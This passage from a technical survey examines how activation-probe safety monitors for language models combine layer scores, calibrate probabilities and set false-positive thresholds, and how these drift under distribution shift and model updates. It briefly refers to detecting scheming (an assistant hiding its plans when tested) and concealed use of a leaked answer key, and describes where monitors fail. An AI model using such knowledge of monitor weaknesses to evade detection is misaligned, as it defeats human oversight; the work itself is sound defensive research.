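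The paper's monitor, Geometry-Lite, gives each layer three scores, based on distances to the average safe and unsafe activations, distances to the nearest training examples, and a linear probe. It summarises how each score varies across layers with 13 numbers, such as the final value and the share of layers on the unsafe side, then combines all 39 numbers with logistic regression. Its AUROC was 0.955 on familiar benchmarks and 0.898 on held-out ones, almost the same as plain stacking.

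Sim and Park tested which groups of the 39 numbers matter. The numbers that describe how far the scores lie on the safe or unsafe side performed as well alone as the full set. Those that describe how the score changes from layer to layer added almost nothing, which suggests that a monitor can leave them out with little loss in performance.

Before comparing methods, the researchers named BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as the three hardest benchmarks. The next table shows how each layer-scoring method performed when one of these was held out.

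| How Geometry-Lite scores each layer | AUROC, all benchmarks in training | AUROC, hard benchmark held out | Detection at 5% false positives, hard benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class averages | 0.883 | 0.837 | 38% |
| Distance to nearest examples | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.825 | 34% |
| Class averages and nearest examples | 0.941 | 0.773 | 16% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29% |

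The simplest score does best on the hard benchmarks, though it is clearly the worst on familiar data. Combining it with the nearest-example score gives a lower result than either alone. The final classifier had presumably learned to rely on the nearest examples, which were much more informative on the training benchmarks than on a new one. As in the two-layer problem, the weights fit a relationship between scores that no longer holds.

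The advantage of class means may depend on a single dataset, since one unusual result can determine the average across only three benchmarks. In the stacked comparison, class means were far ahead on ToxicChat, barely ahead on PKU-SafeRLHF and behind on BeaverTails.

### How much of the loss is overfitting

Sim and Park explain the pattern by comparing each score's separation on the six training benchmarks with that on the held-out one. On the hard benchmarks, linear probes kept 31% of their training separation, while the two kinds of class-mean score kept 92% and 95%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that linear probes lose more than two thirds of what they learned when the distribution shifts.

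But the researchers measured the training separation on the same prompts they used to fit the probes. Each split has about 2,000 training prompts, while the activation vector at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can memorise the labels. Memorising them inflates the probe's training separation before any shift.

The loss can be divided into steps using another table in the paper. Each step is a change in the average separation of the linear probes in the last third of the layers, converted to the definition used here.

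| Prompts | Separation |
|---|---|
| Training prompts | 3.96 |
| New prompts from all seven benchmarks | 2.18 |
| New prompts from the three hard benchmarks, with all seven in training | 1.51 |
| Prompts from a hard benchmark that was held out | 1.20 |

Overfitting accounts for about 65% of the total drop, the part that appears between the training prompts and new prompts from the same sources. Another 24% arises because the three benchmarks are harder even for probes trained on them. The remaining 11% comes from leaving a benchmark out of training. These shares are approximate because the third row pools the three benchmarks and the fourth averages their separate results, but distribution shift is clearly not the main cause of the reported loss.

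The overall conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. On the held-out hard benchmarks, the class-mean scores had higher separation than the linear probes, about 1.35 compared with 1.20. They also lost less separation, mostly because a difference between two averages can't overfit as badly as a fitted boundary. Stronger penalties on the linear probes might have closed much of the gap. The measure also uses the absolute difference between the class means, so a layer whose scores had reversed would still count as well separated.

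### Choosing weights for unfamiliar data

Stacking with out-of-fold scores protects the weights from overfitted probes, but not from shift, because random folds put prompts from every source in both the training and held-out data. A designer can instead make each source its own fold, so that the probes scoring a source were not trained on it. The second model then learns which layers stay useful on unfamiliar sources.

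Neither Sim and Park nor Fomin fitted layer weights this way, so a benefit is reasonable to expect but has no direct evidence. The main limit is the number of sources. Seven benchmarks may supply thousands of prompts, but they are only seven examples of a shift, and 32 free weights could fit the peculiarities of all seven. Equal weights or a strong penalty would still be necessary. A source with only one label must also be paired with examples of the other label, because attacks alone can't show how well a layer separates attacks from safe prompts.

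A more cautious designer can choose weights for the worst source. If source $m$ has separations $\delta_m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_m$, these weights are

$$w^*=\arg\max_w\;\min_m\;\frac{w^\top\delta_m}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_m w}}.$$

Suppose the two-layer monitor has data from two sources. Source A has the original separations of 1.5 and 1.2, but layer 1's separation in source B is only 0.9. The correlation is 0.9 in both sources.

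| Weights | Separation, source A | Separation, source B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to A | 1.54 | 0.68 |
| Equal, also the best for the average of A and B | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Worst-case | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The worst-case rule ignores layer 1 and uses layer 2 alone, because only layer 2 works equally well on both sources. This guarantees 1.20 but gives up 0.34 on source A, which is a poor choice if nearly all traffic resembles A. One mislabelled or unusually hard source can also determine the weights for all the others. And if no layer can detect a certain danger, like the insecure code in Feng and colleagues' test, every choice of weights is equally bad on that source, so the rule has no basis for choosing among them.

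Fomin tried milder ways of balancing sources while training a single-layer probe. Giving small datasets more weight lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.5 to 1 point, and balancing the types of attack lowered it by 0.8. Removing the directions that identified datasets lowered accuracy by 1.75 points overall. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, apparently because the same directions also carry information about safety. None of the seven remedies came close to eliminating the accuracy gap between familiar and new data.

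Class-mean probes are the other obvious candidate, but the evidence on them conflicts. Sim and Park's results favour them on some new benchmarks. In Fomin's test on held-out datasets, a class-mean probe that used Mahalanobis distance classified 76.0% of prompts correctly, against 81.8% for logistic regression. On BIPIA, the figures were 32% and 63%. However, the class-mean probe raised fewer false alarms on ordinary emails. It also read only one layer, so the result is weak evidence about averaging class-mean scores over many layers. A developer with several data sources can train both kinds of probe and compare them on held-out sources, which takes little extra work once the activations are stored.

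Training on more varied data helps detect some kinds of failure. When Feng and colleagues added six of their seven kinds of failure to the training data and tested on the seventh, detection of scheming, in which an assistant notices it is being tested and hides its plans, rose from 37% to 82%. Detection of insecure code rose only from 0% to 1.9%.

### Disagreement between layers as a warning

A monitor can't measure its own detection rate on new traffic without labels, but it can check whether the layers still relate to each other as they did before. In the two-layer example, layer 2's score for a safe prompt should be about 0.9 times layer 1's. The difference,

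$$r=s_2-0.9\,s_1,$$

has a standard deviation of 0.44 among safe prompts. If all layer 1 scores rise by 0.5, the average of $r$ moves by about one standard deviation. For a single prompt this is weak evidence. A threshold that normally gives 1% of safe prompts a warning would give one to 6% of the shifted ones. Over 100 prompts, though, the average of $r$ would lie ten standard errors from its old value, so a developer would notice the change almost immediately.

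If both layers rise by 0.5, the average of $r$ moves by only 0.11 standard deviations, which is too little to detect reliably with 100 prompts. The plain average of the two scores would move by five standard errors. Tracking both makes sense because each is most sensitive to a change that the other largely misses. With more layers, the $\Sigma^{-1}$ distance used when only safe examples are available serves the same purpose as $r$ for all of them at once.

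Neither quantity identifies a harmful prompt. Unsafe prompts in this example move $r$ by only a third of a standard deviation, and a shift in ordinary traffic can move it much further. If nearly all the traffic is safe, a layer can stop separating unsafe prompts from safe ones without any visible change in the traffic. Deliberate pressure on a monitor can also make all its layers fail together.

Feng and colleagues' results show that disagreement can be a weak detector. They trained five copies of their classifier and used the highest of the five scores, expecting the copies to disagree on unfamiliar conversations. Average detection of the seven new kinds of failure fell from 31.3% to 29.5%, because the copies' scores were highly correlated. Layers of a single model are even less independent than separately trained copies.

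Adding a Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations to the classifier's score helped more, raising average detection of the new kinds to 38.1%. But the combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, none of which the classifier alone had flagged. After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the safe examples, the rate fell to 7.6%, with average detection unchanged. A developer could therefore send unfamiliar prompts to a reviewer or a slower classifier instead of blocking them, and add the harmless ones to the safe set.

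## Calibrating the combined score and setting its threshold

Every combining rule produces one fused score $S$ per prompt. Even if $S$ ranks prompts well, the developer still has to decide how high it must be for the monitor to flag a prompt, and may also want to convert it into a probability to show a human reviewer.

### Ranking, probabilities and false positives

Good ranking, calibrated probabilities and a controlled false-positive rate are separate properties of a monitor. The false-positive rate is controlled if a threshold meant to flag 1% of safe prompts flags 1% of them in use.

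A monitor can be well calibrated, meet a target false-positive rate or rank prompts well without doing the other two. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, a monitor that gives every prompt a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't rank unsafe prompts above safe ones. A monitor that flags 1% of prompts at random has a false-positive rate of 1% but catches only 1% of unsafe prompts. If a developer multiplies every log-odds by ten, the ranking stays the same but the probabilities become far too extreme.

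A team needs a controlled false-positive rate if it can review only a limited number of false alarms, and probabilities if it wants to weigh the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging every prompt with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe minimizes expected harm, but only if the estimated probabilities are accurate around 1%.

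Ignoring correlation breaks a threshold even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a developer adds up 32 layer scores, each with a standard deviation of 1 among safe prompts. If the layers were independent, the sum would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{32}=5.7$, and a threshold 2.33 times that far above the safe mean, at 13.2, would flag 1% of safe prompts. With a within-class correlation of 0.9, the true standard deviation is

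$$\sqrt{32+32\times 31\times 0.9}=30.4.$$

The threshold then lies only 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, and the monitor flags 33% of safe prompts.

A rough estimate of the correlation between layers removes most of the error in the false-positive rate. If the true correlation were 0.9 and a developer assumed 0.8, the detector would flag 1.4% of safe prompts instead of the intended 1%. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the combined scores of known safe prompts is simpler, and it doesn't require assuming that the highest scores follow a bell curve.

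### From a score to a probability

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits a logistic curve to the fused score:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(aS+c)}}.$$

The developer chooses the slope $a$ and the constant $c$ by logistic regression on labelled prompts that were not used to train the probes or the weights. The slope corrects overconfidence or underconfidence, and the constant corrects an offset. If $S$ is the sum of the 32 layers' log-likelihood ratios, the right slope is 1/28.9, or 0.035. If $S$ is their average, the right slope is 1.11.

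Fitting a slope and an intercept doesn't take much data. For the 32-layer monitor with a combined separation of 1.58, the fitted slope has a standard error of about 14% with 100 calibration prompts per class and 4% with 1,000. But the method assumes that the log-odds of a prompt being unsafe rise in a straight line with the score. This holds when the safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves of equal width, but not when the unsafe scores vary more.

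Temperature scaling has only one number to fit. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give its general form, which raises each class's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two classes this becomes

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_\tau)=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{\tau}.$$

A temperature $\tau$ above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them away. Temperature scaling is therefore the same operation as extremizing with a base rate of 50% and a multiplier of $1/\tau$. A prompt scored at 50% stays there, so temperature scaling can't correct an offset. Rahaman and Thiery also tried versions with more parameters, but these overfitted their very small validation sets.

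Isotonic regression drops the assumption about the curve's shape. It sorts the calibration prompts by score and finds the probabilities that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i-p_i)^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_n.$$

Isotonic regression starts from the labels and averages neighbours wherever a higher score has a lower value. If five prompts, from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The top two prompts get a probability of 1 from only two examples, and if a logarithmic pool later used that output, it would override everything else. Isotonic regression therefore needs more data than Platt scaling. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that Platt scaling usually did better with fewer than roughly 1,000 calibration cases.

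The developer of a safety monitor has few unsafe examples to calibrate with. If one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, 10,000 prompts of ordinary traffic contain about ten unsafe ones, which is too few for any of these methods. The developer has to add unsafe prompts from elsewhere and then correct for the inflated base rate.

### Calibrate after combining

Calibrating each layer's probe does not make the combined score calibrated, and the direction of the error depends on the combining rule. Ranjan and Gneiting proved that an average of calibrated probabilities is underconfident. A sum of calibrated log-likelihood ratios from correlated layers is instead overconfident, by a factor of 28.9 in the 32-layer example.

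Rahaman and Thiery point out that averaging helps when the individual forecasts are overconfident, because it causes underconfidence that partly cancels the overconfidence. If a developer calibrates every layer first, the overconfidence is removed and the averaged score is underconfident.

Their remedy, pool-then-calibrate, averages first and then fits a single temperature to the average. It cut the calibration error of a standard ensemble by up to half on several image-classification tasks with few training examples. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reached the same conclusion on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The ensemble worked well with badly calibrated members, but it needed its own calibration even when its members were well calibrated.

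Both studies averaged separately trained networks, which disagree more than the layers of one model. Averaging the probabilities of layers that nearly always agree barely harms calibration, so adding their log-odds is the greater risk. Fitting a slope to the combined score corrects the miscalibration from either method, so a developer doesn't need to calibrate each layer separately unless the combining rule requires probabilities.

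### Measuring calibration, and a precedent in speaker recognition

Most machine-learning papers report the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. When unsafe prompts are rare, this average can be tiny even if the probabilities for flagged prompts are far too high. Suppose a monitor correctly rates 99,900 prompts at close to zero and rates another 100 at 90%, of which only 20 are unsafe. Reviewers would find 80 of the 100 flagged prompts harmless, yet the expected calibration error is just 0.0007.

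Speaker recognition has a better measure and long experience with correlated scores. A typical system compares two recordings and scores how likely they are to come from the same person. Researchers routinely run several systems on the same pair of recordings, so the scores share errors caused by a noisy line or a bad cold. They combine the scores by logistic regression:

$$\Lambda=a_0+\sum_\ell a_\ell s_\ell .$$

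Logistic regression can combine scores from several layers and calibrate the result in the same step. If the two classes get equal total weight in fitting, it chooses layer weights that allow for correlations between the scores and outputs a log-likelihood ratio. Niko Brümmer wrote widely used software for this method, and Geoffrey Morrison's 2013 tutorial explains it for forensic work. But the result is calibrated only for data like the data used to fit it, and overfitted weights produce overconfident ratios, so the combined score still needs to be calibrated on fresh data.

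Brümmer and Johan du Preez introduced the cost $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$ in 2006 to score such ratios. With $N_1$ unsafe and $N_0$ safe test prompts, it is

$$C_{\mathrm{llr}}=\frac12\left[\frac1{N_1}\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\log_2\!\big(1+e^{-\Lambda_i}\big)+\frac1{N_0}\sum_{\text{safe}}\log_2\!\big(1+e^{\Lambda_i}\big)\right].$$

A monitor that always outputs $\Lambda=0$, which is no evidence either way, scores 1, and one that is always right with complete certainty scores 0. Each class has half the weight however rare it is, so errors on unsafe prompts still show clearly in the score when safe prompts outnumber unsafe ones a thousand to one.

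| Score for the 32 layers, correlation 0.9 | AUROC | $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| No information, always 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| One layer, correct ratio | 0.856 | 0.68 |
| All layers, correct ratio | 0.868 | 0.65 |
| All layers, ratios added as if independent | 0.868 | 8.1 |

The last two rows rank prompts identically, but the ratios in the last row have eight times the loss of ratios that carry no information, because those that favor the wrong answer favor it very strongly. To distinguish poor separation from poor calibration, researchers refit the scores with isotonic regression on the test set itself. The loss that remains comes from poor separation, and the loss that refitting removes comes from poor calibration.

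### Why most flags are wrong when unsafe prompts are rare

If a share $\pi$ of traffic is unsafe, and a monitor has detection rate $P_D$ and false-positive rate $P_F$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi P_D}{\pi P_D+(1-\pi)P_F}.$$

If one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, about 2% of the flags from a monitor that catches 64% of unsafe prompts and flags 3% of safe ones will be correct. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would catch 64 of the 100 unsafe ones and flag 2,997 safe ones. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.064%.

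The false-alarm rate per task can be much higher than the rate per reading, because an agent may call a model dozens of times on one task and the monitor can raise an alarm each time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that if each of $n$ readings of a safe task has a false-alarm rate $p$ and the readings are independent, the task has a false-alarm rate of $1-(1-p)^n$. At 5% per reading, the rate per task is 40% for ten readings and 64% for twenty. If the readings are correlated, the rate per task can be lower, but it never falls below the rate for a single reading.

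Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran into this problem with a model that controls a robot arm. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.972 for recognising the moments before a failure. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on undisturbed runs, warnings were active for only 2.6% of time steps but started an average of 3.3 times per run. A developer can avoid unexpectedly frequent warnings by recording the highest score from each task and setting the threshold from those scores.

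### Thresholds with a guarantee

How many safe prompts does it take to show that the false-positive rate is below some target $\alpha$? Suppose the monitor flags none of $m$ independent safe prompts. If its true rate were $\alpha$ or more, that would happen with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence this has to be no more than 0.05, so

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

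| Target false-positive rate | Safe prompts needed | Detection by the 32-layer monitor at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 62% |
| 5% | 59 | 47% |
| 1% | 299 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7% |

Gao applies the same inequality to choosing a threshold. The developer sorts the $m$ safe scores from highest to lowest and flags anything above the $r$-th. The true false-positive rate of that threshold is unknown, but if the scores have no ties, it follows a beta distribution with parameters $r$ and $m-r+1$, however the scores are distributed. The developer picks the largest $r$ for which 95% of this distribution lies below the target rate. With 999 safe prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score. If even $r=1$ fails, Gao's procedure sets no threshold. This happened in one of Gao's four tests, where 23 independent safe cases were too few even for a 10% target.

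Conformal prediction assumes less and can use a lower threshold. It requires the $m$ safe calibration prompts and the next safe prompt to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new prompt's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ scores, so it exceeds the $r$-th highest calibration score with probability at most $r/(m+1)$. With 999 calibration prompts and a 1% target, the developer can use the tenth-highest score as the threshold.

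This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With the threshold at the tenth-highest of 999 scores, about one calibration set in twenty gives a true false-positive rate above roughly 1.6%. Moving the threshold to the fifth-highest score removes most of that risk and lowers the average rate to 0.5%, but the 32-layer monitor's detection rate falls from about 23% to 16%.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a different bound. With probability $1-\delta$, a threshold's false-positive rate exceeds its target by at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2m}$, where $m$ is the number of prompts. The bound holds for all thresholds at once, so it is loose at the low false-positive rates a safety monitor needs. With 999 prompts, a 1% target and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the rate is at most 5.3%.

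As with combined p-values, correlations between layers can't invalidate these guarantees, but they have other limits.

- Dependence between calibration prompts matters. Ten rewordings of one prompt supply much less evidence than ten separate prompts, and Gao notes that exchangeability without independence isn't enough for the 95% statement.
- The rate is an average over all safe traffic. In Gao's tests with tool-using agents, one text-based comparison monitor flagged 2.7% of safe cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack.
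- A low false-positive rate says nothing about detection. A developer could apply the same method to unsafe prompts to bound the miss rate, but attackers look for prompts unlike those already on file, so exchangeability is hard to defend there.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair after a shift

When only the share of unsafe prompts changes, the developer can correct the probabilities by replacing the old base rate's log-odds with the new one's, as when pooling forecasts. For example, if a monitor calibrated on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts gives a prompt a 90% probability of being unsafe, the corrected probability is only 0.9% when one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker showed in 2002 how to estimate the new share when it is unknown. The developer starts with a guess, uses it to correct the monitor's probability for every prompt in the unlabelled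 traffic, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing much.

The procedure assumes that the scores of safe prompts and of unsafe prompts are each distributed as they were before. When unsafe prompts are rare, this assumption must hold very precisely. In the 32-layer example, raising every safe prompt's score by 0.05 standard deviations lifts the average score as much as if an extra 3% of prompts were unsafe. If the true share of unsafe prompts is 0.1%, an estimate based on the average score would then be about 30 times too high. A developer could estimate the share better by having people label a random sample of prompts, plus a larger fraction of the high-scoring ones.

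Sometimes the mixture of safe traffic changes instead. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues extended conformal prediction to this case in 2019. Each calibration prompt gets a weight $v_i$, equal to how much more common prompts like it are in the new traffic than in the old, and a new prompt with score $S$ and weight $v$ gets the p-value

$$q=\frac{v+\sum_i v_i\,\mathbf 1[S_i\ge S]}{v+\sum_i v_i}.$$

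The developer flags the prompt when $q$ is at most 0.01. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration prompts are long, and long prompts grow from 10% to 60% of safe traffic. Each long prompt then gets a weight of 6 and each short one a weight of 0.44. The usual measure of effective sample size, $(\sum v_i)^2/\sum v_i^2$, is 265, so the threshold is about as uncertain as one from 265 unweighted prompts. The developer must also estimate the weights. If the calibration set contains no Swahili, the developer can't use weighting to learn how safe Swahili prompts will score.

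The most direct remedy is to collect recent safe prompts and reset the threshold. This handles offsets and changes in spread, including changes in the correlation between layers, even if the cause is unknown. Unlabelled traffic is a poor substitute for safe prompts. If attacks make up 5% of a week's traffic, a threshold that always flags the top 1% can catch at most a fifth of them.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it corrects | What it leaves |
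|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | the new share of unsafe prompts | probabilities | offsets, lost separation |
| Weighted conformal threshold | weights for known kinds of safe prompt | false positives from a new mixture | kinds of prompt absent from the calibration set |
| New threshold | recent safe prompts | false positives from offsets and spread | lost separation |
| New Platt scaling | recent labelled prompts of both classes | probabilities | lost separation |

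None of the four remedies restores lost separation. If the layers no longer distinguish a new attack from ordinary requests, the developer has to change the weights or the probes.

### How well thresholds have transferred

Several groups in 2026 tested thresholds under conditions that differed from those used to set them. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for four internal jailbreak detectors on 200 curated instructions from the Dolly collection, then applied them to real chatbot queries. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept the prompts similar but replaced the model under a fixed probe with a later version. Gao moved thresholds between tasks for tool-using agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues set thresholds for their six-layer probes on held-out honest transcripts from the training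 collection, then used the probes to test whether a model had hidden its use of a leaked answer key.

| Source | Monitor | Target | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues | MTK, many layers | 5% | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | linear probe, one layer | 5% | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| Shire and Kim | linear probe, one layer | 1% | up to 15.1% |
| Gao | linear probe, one layer | 10% | 18.7% |
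| Hollinsworth and colleagues, larger models | axial, six layers | 5% | 0% to 7% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, two smallest models | axial and covariance, six layers | 5% | 20% to 97% |

Reading many layers didn't prevent the false-positive rate from drifting. MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 benign and malicious reference prompts at each layer and looks for an unusual pattern across layers. Its false-positive rate drifted at least as far as the single-layer probe's on three of the four models. Part of the drift occurred because both detectors' reference data included Dolly prompts. Other Dolly prompts therefore scored unusually low, which made the threshold too low and caused the detectors to flag too many prompts.

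When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real queries, MTK's false-positive rate returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection rates fell. On Llama-2, the average over twelve kinds of jailbreak dropped from 96.5% to 57.0% for MTK and from 95.4% to 70.5% for the linear probe. The earlier detection rates were possible only because the old thresholds flagged several times as many harmless queries as intended.

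At a 1% target false-positive rate, the method with the higher AUROC sometimes caught fewer attacks. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher AUROC than the single-layer probe (0.962 against 0.938), but it caught 17% of attacks while the probe caught 42%. The same reversal occurred on Mistral. A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK's detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. These attacks all scored within a narrow band, so a threshold slightly above the band misses nearly all of them.

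Shire and Kim's results are more encouraging about repairing a threshold after a model changes. Resetting it on stored safe prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Without a reset, the worst case came from replacing a base Mistral model with its instruction-trained version, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 15.1% while the AUROC moved only from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two later Mistral versions, the threshold became too strict instead, and detection fell from 74% to 37%. In 57 of 63 comparisons, the change in the mean and spread of the safe scores alone predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. A developer can measure both by running the stored prompts through the new model. In a larger set of comparisons, a check based on these two numbers caught 92% of the cases where the false-positive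 rate had doubled or halved, whereas a check based on AUROC caught 2%.

Those probes read one layer. A model update changes every layer, so a fused score will probably drift in the same way, and the same reset should work.

Gao's 10% threshold also had a properly derived certificate, based on 100 independent safe cases. Chance alone would produce a measured false-alarm rate as high as 18.7% less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases evidently differed from the calibration cases, contrary to the certificate's assumption. Another of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. At the looser 10% setting, it caught four, still with no false alarms in the test.

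*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor detector that doesn't use activation probes. The detector tracks how often a model accepts tokens proposed by another model. The paper finds that the signal persists when the task changes, but the right threshold shifts. It recommends setting the threshold on representative traffic.

Fewer studies have measured how well calibrated the probabilities are. McKenzie and colleagues plotted their probes' predicted probabilities against the observed frequencies on six datasets. The probes mostly underestimated the probability that the stakes were high, by amounts that varied with the dataset, so no single temperature or offset would have corrected them all. Their two-stage monitor therefore chose uncertain cases by how close their scores were to the median instead of to 50%. For multi-layer monitors on language models, a literature search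 found tests of thresholds under distribution shift but no comparison of Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression on the combined score.

### Dividing the data

The probes, the layer weights, the calibration and the final test each need prompts that earlier stages haven't used. The probes and layer weights can share one set, though, if the weights are fitted to out-of-fold probe scores. The procedure below is adapted from Gao's, which freezes the result of each stage when that stage ends. The example figures assume 12,000 safe and 2,000 unsafe labelled prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%.

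1. Write down what counts as one case (a prompt, a conversation or a whole task), the target false-positive rate, and the share of unsafe cases expected in use.
2. Divide the data into a fitting set (5,000 safe, 1,200 unsafe), a calibration set (4,000 safe, 400 unsafe) and a test set (3,000 safe, 400 unsafe). Keep rewordings and prompts from one template together. The safe calibration prompts should come from the traffic the monitor will read, not from a curated collection.
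3. On the fitting set, train the probes, produce out-of-fold scores, and choose the layers, the combining rule and any penalties. Retrain the probes on the whole fitting set, then freeze everything that affects the fused score.
4. Score the 4,000 safe calibration prompts. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, put the threshold at the 30th-highest score.
5. If reviewers need probabilities, fit Platt scaling on the whole calibration set and shift the result to the expected base rate. The same prompts can serve steps 4 and 5, because a curve with a positive slope doesn't change their order.
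6. Run the test set once. Report the false-positive rate, the detection rate for each kind of danger, and $C_{\mathrm{llr}}$. Add a second test set from sources absent from the first two stages, as Kramár and colleagues did when they chose thresholds on one distribution and tested on others. Any change made after seeing these results calls for new test data.
7. After each model update, run the stored safe prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. Replace the stored prompts regularly with recent ones that people have checked, and rescore labelled unsafe prompts at the same time, since safe prompts alone can't reveal a loss of detection.
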